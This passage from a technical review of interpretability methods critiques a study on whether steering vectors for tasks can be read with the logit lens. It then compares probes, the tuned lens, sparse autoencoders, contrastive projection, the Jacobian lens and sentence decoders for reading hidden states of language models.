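amount added to "Paris" = max(0, france + signal − 1)
```

When the query is France and there is no signal, the result is max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. A vector that sets the signal to 1 raises the result to 1, and the model answers "Paris". If a second neuron connects Japan with Tokyo in the same way, the same vector produces "Tokyo" for Japan. The vector's own readout is zero for every word, but once the neuron fires, "Paris" is in the state and can be read with the lens from that point on.

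### How the study measured steering and reading

Nadaf tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. The Llama and Mistral models have 32 layers, and Gemma has 42. The 12 tasks include antonyms, country capitals, past tenses, the typical colour of an object, the first letter of a word, and rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "country_capital: {X} →".

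For each template and layer, Nadaf computed a mean-difference vector from 15 queries, running each query once with five examples and once in the template alone. He then added the vector to 50 new prompts without examples and let the model generate up to five tokens, or three for first-letter tasks. The reported accuracy is for the layer and strength that scored best on these same prompts, so it is somewhat inflated.

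The lens score is the share of prompts, run without the vector, in which the correct answer's first token ranks among the top ten at the best layer. The sentiment task has too many possible first words for this test, so Nadaf checked whether the state lay on the correct side of a direction between positive and negative words.

### Unreadable vectors that work

For past tenses, plurals and English-to-Spanish translation, the best vectors in the base version of Llama scored over 0.90. Yet the readout of the past-tense vector includes "deo", "aber" and "aday", and the readout of the antonym vector includes "nts", "ible" and "ward". On average, the share of correct answers among the top 50 tokens ranged from 0.3% in instruction-tuned Llama to 3.5%, or fewer than two tokens, in instruction-tuned Mistral.

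This is still above chance. If a task has 90 possible answers, a random token from Mistral's 32,000-token vocabulary is a correct answer about 0.3% of the time. Mistral's rate is about 12 times as high.

The measure also misses some readable content, because it counts only answers from the test's own list. For the capitals task, the word "capital" or the name of a city that isn't on the list would count as a miss. In base Llama, about 82% of the top tokens for the first-letter task are single characters. A reader would suspect a task about letters, but very few of those characters can have counted as correct, because the model's average is only 0.4% correct answers.

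Depth probably explains part of why the readouts make no sense. In Llama, the vectors for capitals, past tenses and plurals worked best at layers 2 to 8, far from the unembedding. By contrast, the trained sentiment vector of Yang and colleagues, from layer 24 of a similar model, had a clearly readable list. Nadaf's lists are therefore good evidence that an effective early vector can be unreadable, but they provide little evidence about vectors from the late layers.

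### Counting the four combinations

Nadaf calls a task steerable in a given model if accuracy with the vector reaches 0.10, and readable if the lens score reaches 0.10. The 12 tasks and six models give 72 task-model pairs.

| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected to find tasks that the lens could read but the vector couldn't steer. He treats the small number of such cases, three out of 72, as a central result. But only four pairs failed the steering threshold, so at most four such cases were possible.

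Few pairs failed because the threshold is very low. In 42 of the 72 pairs, the model's accuracy is at least 0.10 without a vector, so a vector that did nothing would count as successful steering. For example, base Llama gives the right antonym in 46% of the bare prompts. A better definition of success would require a minimum gain over the bare prompt.

An early version of the preprint also states that steering beats the lens for every task in every model. The three exceptions in the table contradict this, and the detailed scores contain 12 task-model pairs in which the lens does better. Six involve the sentiment task, where telling positive from negative is easier than writing the correct text. The other six are capitalisation, reversing a word and translation into Spanish in both versions of Mistral.

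The number of steerable but unreadable pairs is 10 in some of Nadaf's analyses and 14 in others. The most likely reason is that the count of 10 uses the easier test for the sentiment task, while the count of 14 appears to use the top-ten test for all tasks. Under the top-ten test, the lens would probably fail on most of the sentiment pairs, which would move about four of them from the first cell of the table to the second. This test would also reduce the number of exceptions from three to two, which matches the table behind the count of 14.

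### The lens reads a different state

One of the largest gaps is on the capitals task in base Llama. With the vector, the model scored 0.880 on its best template and 0.665 on average across all eight, while the lens score peaked at 0.056. Nadaf concludes that the vector makes the model produce an answer that can't be decoded with the model's own unembedding at any layer.

But the lens score peaked at layer 32, the last one, where the lens gives the model's own output. Without the vector, the model named the right capital in about 8% of the bare prompts, close to the lens score. The two numbers show that Llama rarely names the capital without the vector and usually does with it. They would be the same even if the vector made the capital's name clearly readable in every later layer, because the lens was never applied to a state that contained the vector.

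The timing evidence has the same limitation. Where Nadaf could measure both, the best layer for adding the vector came a median of 12 layers before the first layer where the lens could read the answer. This fits the idea that the vector starts a computation that takes many layers. But the lens readings come from runs without the vector, and adding it might make the answer readable earlier or later.

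### After steering

Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered states, a comparison necessary to support his claim. For capitals in base Llama, the correct token reached the top ten in at most 7.8% of prompts, at any later layer and with any template. For first letters, the maximum was 3.5%. In instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, the vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens score from 0.012 to 0.918 in one template.

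Nadaf infers that in Mistral the vector leads to readable answers in the middle of the network, while in Llama and Gemma it changes attention or the MLPs without leaving a visible trace.

The two scores for Llama can't measure the same output. The later layers include the last, where the lens gives the probabilities from which the steered model picks its next token. If the model answers 88% of prompts correctly and gives the answer first, the correct token must rank first at that layer in about 88% of prompts. Yet the lens places it in the top ten in at most 7.8%.

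This could have happened in several ways. The model might begin with another token, such as a quotation mark or "the", and give the capital afterwards, which would count towards the accuracy score but not the lens score. The lens score might be based on the wrong version of the word, since "Paris" with and without a preceding space are different tokens. The readings after steering might have used a weaker vector, or left out the last layer despite the description.

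A mismatch in tokens or position is very likely in the first-letter task, because the gap between the model's answers and the lens readout appears even without a vector. Without steering, instruction-tuned Gemma gives the right letter in 41% of bare prompts, but the correct token is in the lens's top ten in at most 8.1%. Nadaf looked for the letter without a preceding space, whereas a model that continues "The first letter of apple is" would normally produce the letter with a space. First letters account for three of the ten steerable but unreadable pairs.

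The contrast between model families is also less clear than the near-zero changes in Llama suggest, since those tasks were selected because the lens had already failed on them. Across all 12 tasks, the largest change in the lens score correlates with steering accuracy at 0.84 in base Llama and 0.82 in the instruction-tuned version, so vectors that work well in Llama tend to change the lens score more. In instruction-tuned Mistral, the capitals vector changed the lens score by only 0.078, so whether the change is small may depend on the task as much as on the model.

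Nadaf offers two further signals of the split, but neither separates Mistral from both other families. The first is activation patching between runs with vectors from different templates. In an early version of the results, patching restored more correct answers in Llama (about 0.28 on average) than in instruction-tuned Gemma (0.10), but these two families supposedly share a mechanism. The figures also changed considerably in a later version, where the best recovery for capitals in base Gemma rose from 0.33 to 0.87. The second signal is the length of the vectors, which correlates positively with transfer only in instruction-tuned Mistral (0.13) and not in base Mistral (−0.01).

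Even a clean contrast would be hard to generalise from one base model per family, because steering varied widely among the models Da Silva and colleagues tested.

### Could a better decoder find the answers?

An answer might be present in a hidden state but in a form that the unembedding can't read. To test this, Nadaf first used a tuned lens with one scale and one offset for each dimension:

```
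corrected state = a ⊙ h + b
```

For each layer, he fitted a and b to bring the corrected state close to the state after the last layer. The correction made only one of the 14 unreadable pairs readable, first letters in instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128. It slightly lowered the average lens score in four of the six models.

The simplicity of this lens makes its failure less convincing, because a stronger decoder may still succeed. The lens's correction can stretch or shift each dimension but can't combine dimensions, so it would miss an answer that a rotation would reveal. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues uses a full matrix, which can combine them. Nadaf argues instead that the simplicity makes the failure more convincing, and concludes that a difference in format between layers doesn't explain the gap.

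The second test used a stronger decoder, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units that scores every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained it on unsteered states and tested it on queries it hadn't seen in any template. Since a probe can learn which answers are common without using the state, he also trained a control probe with the answers shuffled among the queries. He counted a pair as readable if the probe's top-ten accuracy was at least 0.10 and exceeded the control's by at least 0.05.

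The table shows the ten pairs in the steerable but unreadable group. IT stands for instruction-tuned. "With vector" is the accuracy on the best template, and the last three columns are top-ten scores.

| Model | Task | Without vector | With vector | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Capital | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Llama base | Category of a thing | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
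| Llama IT | First letter | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Gemma IT | First letter | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Mistral IT | Capital | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Llama base | Colour | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Gemma IT | Colour | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Mistral IT | Colour | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
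| Mistral IT | Synonym | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

The probe passed the test for the first five pairs. Nadaf describes the answers for these pairs as nonlinearly encoded, but a linear probe might have found them too. For first letters, the probe may simply have corrected the token mismatch. It learned from the training data which token counts as the answer, so it could produce "A" without a space from a state in which the model was about to write "A" with one.

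The other five pairs are the basis for Nadaf's statement that some answers are invisible to every decoder he tried. Three of them concern colours, and the dataset has only about eight, so a probe that always lists the most common ones will nearly always have the right one in its top ten. The control did this, which left the real probe no room to do better. Top-one accuracy would have been a more useful measure. Guessing common letters is probably part of the problem for base Llama's first letters too.

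For the synonym pair, most answers in the test set would never have appeared as answers in training, so the probe had little chance to learn their tokens. This problem affects every task in which each query has its own answer. For plurals in base Gemma, the plain logit lens found 80% of the answers, while the much more powerful probe found none. A failure of this probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Its partial success on capitals is also hard to interpret, since it would have had to output cities that had mostly not appeared as answers in training.

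### What does the vector tell the model?

Most of Nadaf's bare prompts still name the task, as in "The capital of France is" or "antonym(hot) =". A model that fails on such a prompt may have identified the task but continued with something like "a beautiful city". The vector may then only need to make the model answer immediately and in one word.

Subtracting the bare prompt makes this more likely. Both averages come from prompts that name the task, so the subtraction should cancel some of the task information and leave whatever the examples add about format. Some scores suggest that format matters a great deal. Instruction-tuned Gemma gives the right first letter in 41% of bare prompts but in only 15% of prompts with five examples. With a vector computed from such five-example prompts, it averages 75%, though the examples are very unlikely to have taught it what a first letter is.

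The vectors transfer well between templates. Nadaf grouped the templates into four styles (natural sentences, symbols, questions and formal descriptions), and transfer between styles was about as good as transfer within a style. In instruction-tuned Llama, average accuracy was 0.66 in both cases. The vector therefore carries more than one template's wording. But the source and target prompts always shared a task, so a vector that meant "answer in one word" could have transferred just as well. Adding the antonym vector to prompts about capitals would test this. If it also made the model name capitals, the vector would be supplying the format.

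The similarity between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether they can replace each other. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity of vectors from two templates explains at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer accuracy. How well a vector works on its own template predicts transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf also counts the pairs with a similarity above 0.80 that transfer poorly, but in four of the six models this count is larger than the total number of pairs above 0.80, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

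The evidence still supports the claim that a vector can act as an instruction to later layers without promoting the words of the answer. The unreadable token lists for past tenses and plurals support this even if the instruction concerns only the form of the answer. The French vector in GPT-J is better evidence that a vector can carry an instruction about the task itself, because the prompts in that test contained neither examples nor a description of the task. In both cases, a researcher who judged the vector by its top tokens would have discarded a working vector.

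## How do other ways of reading a hidden state compare?

Other methods can find task information that a list of top tokens misses, but most of them need training, labels or a well-chosen second prompt. Sparse autoencoders have given the most detailed account of task vectors so far, and have revealed features that make a small model perform a particular task. The Jacobian lens, a newer readout, makes the middle layers easier to read, and experiments with it show that a word can appear in a readout without influencing the answer.

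### Classifiers and the tuned lens

A trained classifier, or probe, assigns a hidden state one of the labels its designer chose, such as "sentiment" or "translation", so it can't name a task the designer left out. A powerful classifier may also memorise which inputs go with which labels. Researchers check for this by comparing accuracy on the real labels with accuracy on a control task, like the shuffled answers in Nadaf's test.

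```
selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels
```

An accuracy of 95% is impressive if the control reaches 20%, but not if it reaches 90%.

The tuned lens returns a list of tokens instead of a label. Its correction for each layer consists of a matrix A and an offset b, trained to match the model's final output:

```
logits = W_U · Norm(A h + b)
```

The tuned lens needs no task labels, but it is poorly suited to reading tasks because it is trained to match the model's final output. If the model eventually answers "negative", a correction that turns an intermediate "sentiment" into "negative" improves that match. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens often skipped ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. They considered it less useful than the plain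 logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

### Splitting a task vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

```
f = activation( W_enc h + b_enc )          (most entries are zero)
h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + ... + b_dec
```

Each dictionary vector d_i, together with its strength f_i, is a feature. Training uses hidden states from ordinary text and needs no labels. It rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then work out what a feature means by reading the passages where it is most active.

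In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025), Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers. They made task vectors by averaging the hidden states at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small". They worked mainly at layer 12, one of the middle layers where such vectors had the strongest effect.

Passing a task vector straight through the autoencoder gave poor results. On average, more than ten features were active, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector worked less well than the original. One likely reason is that the autoencoder had learned from single hidden states, whereas a task vector is an average of many. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore developed a cleaning procedure:

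1. Start from the weights θ that the autoencoder gives to the features of the task vector.
2. Build a vector v_θ from these weights, add it to prompts without examples, and measure how probable the model finds the correct answers.
3. Adjust θ by gradient descent to minimise

```
loss(θ) = −log P(correct answer | query, v_θ) + λ · (sum of |θ_i|)
```

The second term adds a penalty for every active feature. If λ were 0.01, removing a feature with a weight of 5 would lower the second term by 0.05, so cleaning would keep the feature only if removing it raised the first term by more than 0.05. Across several Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features and preserved the vector's effect.

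Cleaning does more than read a hidden state, because it trains on correct answers. It therefore has the same limitation as the learned vectors of Yang and colleagues, and finding the features the model uses on real few-shot prompts required further experiments.

### Detecting and executing a task

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, these are most active on the token just before a task's answer. The feature for antonyms, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". A later search of the features active in few-shot prompts found a second group, called task-detection features, which are active when an instance of the task is complete. The table shows how each group's total activation is spread across the tokens of few-shot prompts.

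| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Answer in an example | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.01% |

This suggests that the model detects the task at the answers and prepares to perform it at the arrows. To test the connection, the researchers removed the detection features while keeping all attention weights fixed. The activation of the execution features dropped substantially for most tasks, but the connection was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and forming "-ing" verbs.

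Adding a single execution feature to a prompt without examples usually helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. The scores were clipped, though, which may hide cases where a feature made another task worse. The translation tasks were less separate because they shared a general translation feature, but they also needed another feature for the language. The top tokens for GPT-J's French, German and Spanish vectors did not show which language was which, so features can reveal a distinction that a short vocabulary readout misses.

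No single feature accounts for a whole task. Kharlapenko and colleagues ranked combinations of feature and token type in layers 10 to 17 by their estimated effect on the answers, kept the top ones, and set the rest to zero. They measured how much performance remained as

```
faithfulness = (score with top features − score with none) / (full score − score with none)
```

If the model scored 0.9 normally, 0.1 with no features and 0.58 with the selected ones, faithfulness would be 0.6. Reaching 0.6 took about 500 combinations on average. When the researchers instead removed a task's most important combinations until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, performance dropped mainly on that task and closely related ones.

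Feature names are still interpretations. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* shows that peak activations can mislead, although it studies averaged emotion vectors rather than autoencoder features. At least 52% of its vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. An antonym feature that is active on "and" has the same problem, because its meaning is apparent only from the surrounding text.

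### Subtracting one prompt from another

At intermediate layers, a logit lens often gives the same common words for very different prompts. In Phi-2, a 32-layer model with 2.7 billion parameters, the readouts for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" both contained words such as "not" and "more". Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, removes this shared part by subtracting one hidden state from the other before the readout:

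```
W_U h_A − W_U h_B = W_U (h_A − h_B)
```

The highest-scoring tokens describe prompt A and the lowest-scoring ones describe prompt B. For the two dogs, one end had "fried", "crispy" and "delicious", and the other had "grooming", "Paw" and "breeds". The method needs no training and is the same as reading a mean-difference vector through the logit lens, but with a single pair of prompts. Tuomi leaves out the final normalisation, and this omission did not change the top five tokens in Phi-2.

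The token position of a readout determines whether the readout describes a task or an answer. Tuomi compared "The capital of Japan is" with "The currency of Japan is" at two tokens in the late layers.

| Position | Capital minus currency | Currency minus capital |
|---|---|---|
| "Japan" | "capitals", "city", "Population" | "pegged", "denomination", "devalue" |
| "is" | "Tokyo", "London", "Paris" | "yen", "dollar", "yuan" |

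After "Japan", both prompts continue with "is", so this prediction cancels and words for the relation remain. After "is", the predictions differ, and the answers fill the list. The same idea could help with sentiment, by comparing two tasks on the same film review at the word "Label", where both prompts continue with a colon. Tuomi's example is easier because the prompts contain the words "capital" and "currency", which the readout may partly reflect. The paper mentions function vectors only as a subject for future work.

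A difference can also contain components that don't affect the prediction. Tuomi built separate directions for food, pets and temperature, and the hot-dog difference had a sizeable component along each. At layer 20, he moved the cold-dog state along these directions and measured how the next-token probability divided between food and animal words. Adding food alone gave food words a share of 3%, and removing the pet component alone gave 1%. Together, the two changes gave 98%. Temperature had no effect, alone or in combination.

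The readout may also miss a distinction in the state. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food word was only 60th at the word "dog", although a linear classifier classified "hot dog" as food with near certainty. Averaging several contrasts, such as "hot dog" minus "angry dog" and "hot dog" minus "pet dog", raised the top food word to 20th. In Pythia-1.4B, averaging raised it from 17th to third.

### How much does one token prove?

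Tuomi tested whether the same words appear when only the random starting point of training changes. He read four contrasts in five versions of Pythia-410M with the same architecture and training data. To compare two top-ten lists, he used the Jaccard index:

```
Jaccard = number of shared tokens / number of distinct tokens in both lists
```

The average index was 0.08, so a typical pair of models shared one or two of their top ten tokens. Two lists with one token in common have an index of 1/19 (about 0.05), and lists with two in common have an index of 2/18 (about 0.11).

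The sentiment contrast compared "The film was absolutely wonderful and I" with the same sentence about a terrible film. On the positive side, the leading legible tokens included "aug", "capture", "tail" and "empre", depending on the model, and these have no obvious link to sentiment. Yet when Tuomi compared words chosen for each end of a contrast, the expected end scored higher in all 20 combinations of model and contrast, by 2.8 to 5.9.

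A fixed set of test words can therefore reveal a distinction that the top tokens don't show. But these prompts contain "wonderful" and "terrible", so a positive margin could come from those words and not from a judgement about the film. The index also exaggerates the disagreement, since it treats "capture" and "captures" as unrelated. Three of the four contrasts end in different words, such as "hot" and "cold", which breaks Tuomi's rule that the final tokens should match. But the sentiment prompts both end in "I", so a mismatch in final tokens can't explain their fragments.

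A high rank can also be due to chance. Even a random vector will point slightly towards some token, simply because there are so many. Tuomi estimates the largest share of its squared length that would lie along any one token's direction as

```
f* = 2 ln(2V) / ( d + 2 ln(2V) )
```

where V is the vocabulary size and d the number of dimensions. For Phi-2, f* is 0.89%. At the end of the hot-dog prompt, "delicious" accounted for 1.9%, well above this threshold. At the word "dog", "fried" topped the list with only 0.6%. A token with a long unembedding vector can rank first without being especially close to the hidden state.

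The same calculation makes the interpretation of the safety vector in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* look less certain. The vector's top ten tokens have scores of 0.07 to 0.08, which the paper describes as cosine similarities. The paper uses Gemma 3 12B, and in a model of that size, a random vector's closest token would have a cosine of about 0.08. The evidence for the interpretation must therefore come from the tokens' shared meaning, and that evidence is weaker than it looks because near-synonyms have similar vectors.

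### Vectors for emotions

Vectors for content may be easier to read than vectors for tasks, because many concepts have a one-word name. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 earlier in 2026. Hollowell repeated the analysis in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, with 1,200 stories for each emotion. The Gemma vectors promote words for their emotions, though the lists of promoted words are noisier and more multilingual than in Claude.

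Copying probably doesn't explain these words. Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand and found none that used its emotion's name or an obvious variant. But few-shot prompts usually contain the answers that later appear in the readout. The emotion vectors are also averaged over far more text than most task vectors.

Layer depth complicates the comparison between content and tasks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the readable safety vector came from layer 22. For two of the unreadable kinds, the researchers' best layers were 2 (for a vector about the function 3x + 2) and 15 (for one about Tokyo). These vectors may be harder to read because of what they represent, or just because they come from earlier layers.

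Mishandling normalisation weights is another source of error. Gemma 2 stores a weight w for each dimension but multiplies by 1 + w. If two stored weights are −0.5 and 1, the correct factors are 0.5 and 2. A researcher who multiplied by the stored weights instead would give the first dimension the wrong sign, and tokens could rise in the list because the vector points away from them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* explicitly multiplies by 1 + w to avoid this error.

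### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that later layers leave the hidden state unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates how they transform it on average. Gurnee and colleagues slightly change a hidden state at one position and calculate the effect on the final states at that position and all later ones. They average the resulting matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts:

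```
J_ℓ    = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over t′ ≥ t and many prompts
logits = W_U · Norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ )
```

The method needs no labels or training. It reduces to the logit lens if J_ℓ is the identity matrix, and the two methods give similar results in the last several layers. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly even if the model isn't about to write it.

The toy model from the previous section shows what this could mean for task vectors. There, a neuron adds to "Paris" when a state contains both France and a task signal, so the signal alone has an empty logit-lens readout. Suppose the neuron is active in 2% of the contexts used for the J-lens, and that increasing the signal by 1 increases "Paris" by 1 in those contexts and has no effect elsewhere. The signal's average effect on "Paris" is then 0.02. If other neurons handle other countries in the same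 way, the J-lens readout will list capitals, although the signal promotes none of them directly.

The result would still be a list of possible answers, not a name for the task. Adler and colleagues also got such a list when they used the J-lens on vectors for country capitals. Tasks that rarely occur in ordinary text could have averages too small to distinguish from noise.

Words for a task did appear in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of the copied sentence. This is a clear reason to look for task names before the final layers, although the first third of the network was mostly unreadable.

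There are two ways to read a vector with the J-lens, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both. One ranks all tokens by how strongly the vector points towards them. The other approximates the vector as a sum of a few token directions with non-negative weights. If a vector points exactly towards "positive", and "favourable" has a cosine of 0.6 with it, both words will rank high, but the sum can use just "positive". The second method should therefore list fewer of the near-synonyms that make sentiment lists look so convincing.

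### When a readable word has no effect

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the words affected the model's answer by swapping one word's direction for another's. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contained "spider". When they replaced its direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

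The same test partly failed with a Spanish passage. The word "Spanish" was equally readable whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the named language, and it changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, so that task did not depend on the word.

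A task can also depend on a property whose name is absent from the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model gave one, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. The word appeared when they asked for the part of speech instead. The absence of "sentiment" from a readout is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a sentiment task.

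They use the name "J-space" for the directions that this lens can read, which account for at most 10% of the variation in the models' hidden states. They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness for information that many brain processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the comparison to general readers in July.

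This small part can still be important. In vectors that represent single concepts, it contained a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping only that part put the new concept in the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was swapped instead. These trials asked the model to name a concept, so the result may not hold for vectors that make a model carry out a task.

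Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position affected some tasks much more than others. Performance on analogies and translation fell below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, while sentiment classification was almost unchanged. However, the researchers didn't remove directions for any token among the ten most likely outputs, which would normally include the labels "positive" and "negative". Polarity words may therefore still play a part in classifying sentiment, since the test shows only that the model can do the task almost as well without the words that were removed.

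### Descriptions in sentences

All these vocabulary methods return separate tokens, so none can directly state that a prompt asks for "the sentiment of a film review". Gurnee and colleagues discuss three kinds of decoder that produce sentences:

- Researchers patch the hidden state into a new prompt and have the same model describe it.
- They train a model to answer questions about hidden states.
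- They train a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a hidden state into text and then reconstructs the state from the text alone.

These decoders can express relations and ideas that take several words. They take more compute than a lens, and they can produce fluent descriptions with no basis in the hidden state. The discussion doesn't mention any tests on task vectors.

Such a test would need controls, because a state from the film prompt contains traces of the review and the labels, and a capable decoder could guess the task from these even if the state had no separate representation of it. Averaging states over many prompts, with "cat" and "dog" as labels, would remove some of these clues. With a natural-language autoencoder, researchers could also test causality by inserting the reconstructed vector into a prompt without examples and checking whether the model performs the described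 task.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Training needed | What it reads | Causal check | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Tokens that the state would promote directly | Insert the vector into another prompt | Misses information that later layers must convert |
| Classifier | Labelled hidden states | Which of the chosen tasks the state belongs to | Change the state along the classifier's direction | Finds information that the model may not use |
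| Tuned lens | A correction for each layer | Tokens that predict the final output | None built in | Skips ahead to the answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large dictionary; correct answers for cleaning | Features that detect or execute a task | Add or remove a feature | Features need human interpretation, and a task may involve hundreds |
| Contrastive projection | None | Tokens that separate two prompts | Move one state towards the other | Depends on the choice of prompts |
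| Jacobian lens | None, but an average over many prompts | Words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later | Exchange or remove a word's direction | Reads single tokens only, and few in early layers |
| Sentence decoder | None for patching; a trained decoder otherwise | A description in ordinary language | Insert a vector rebuilt from the description | Invents plausible descriptions |
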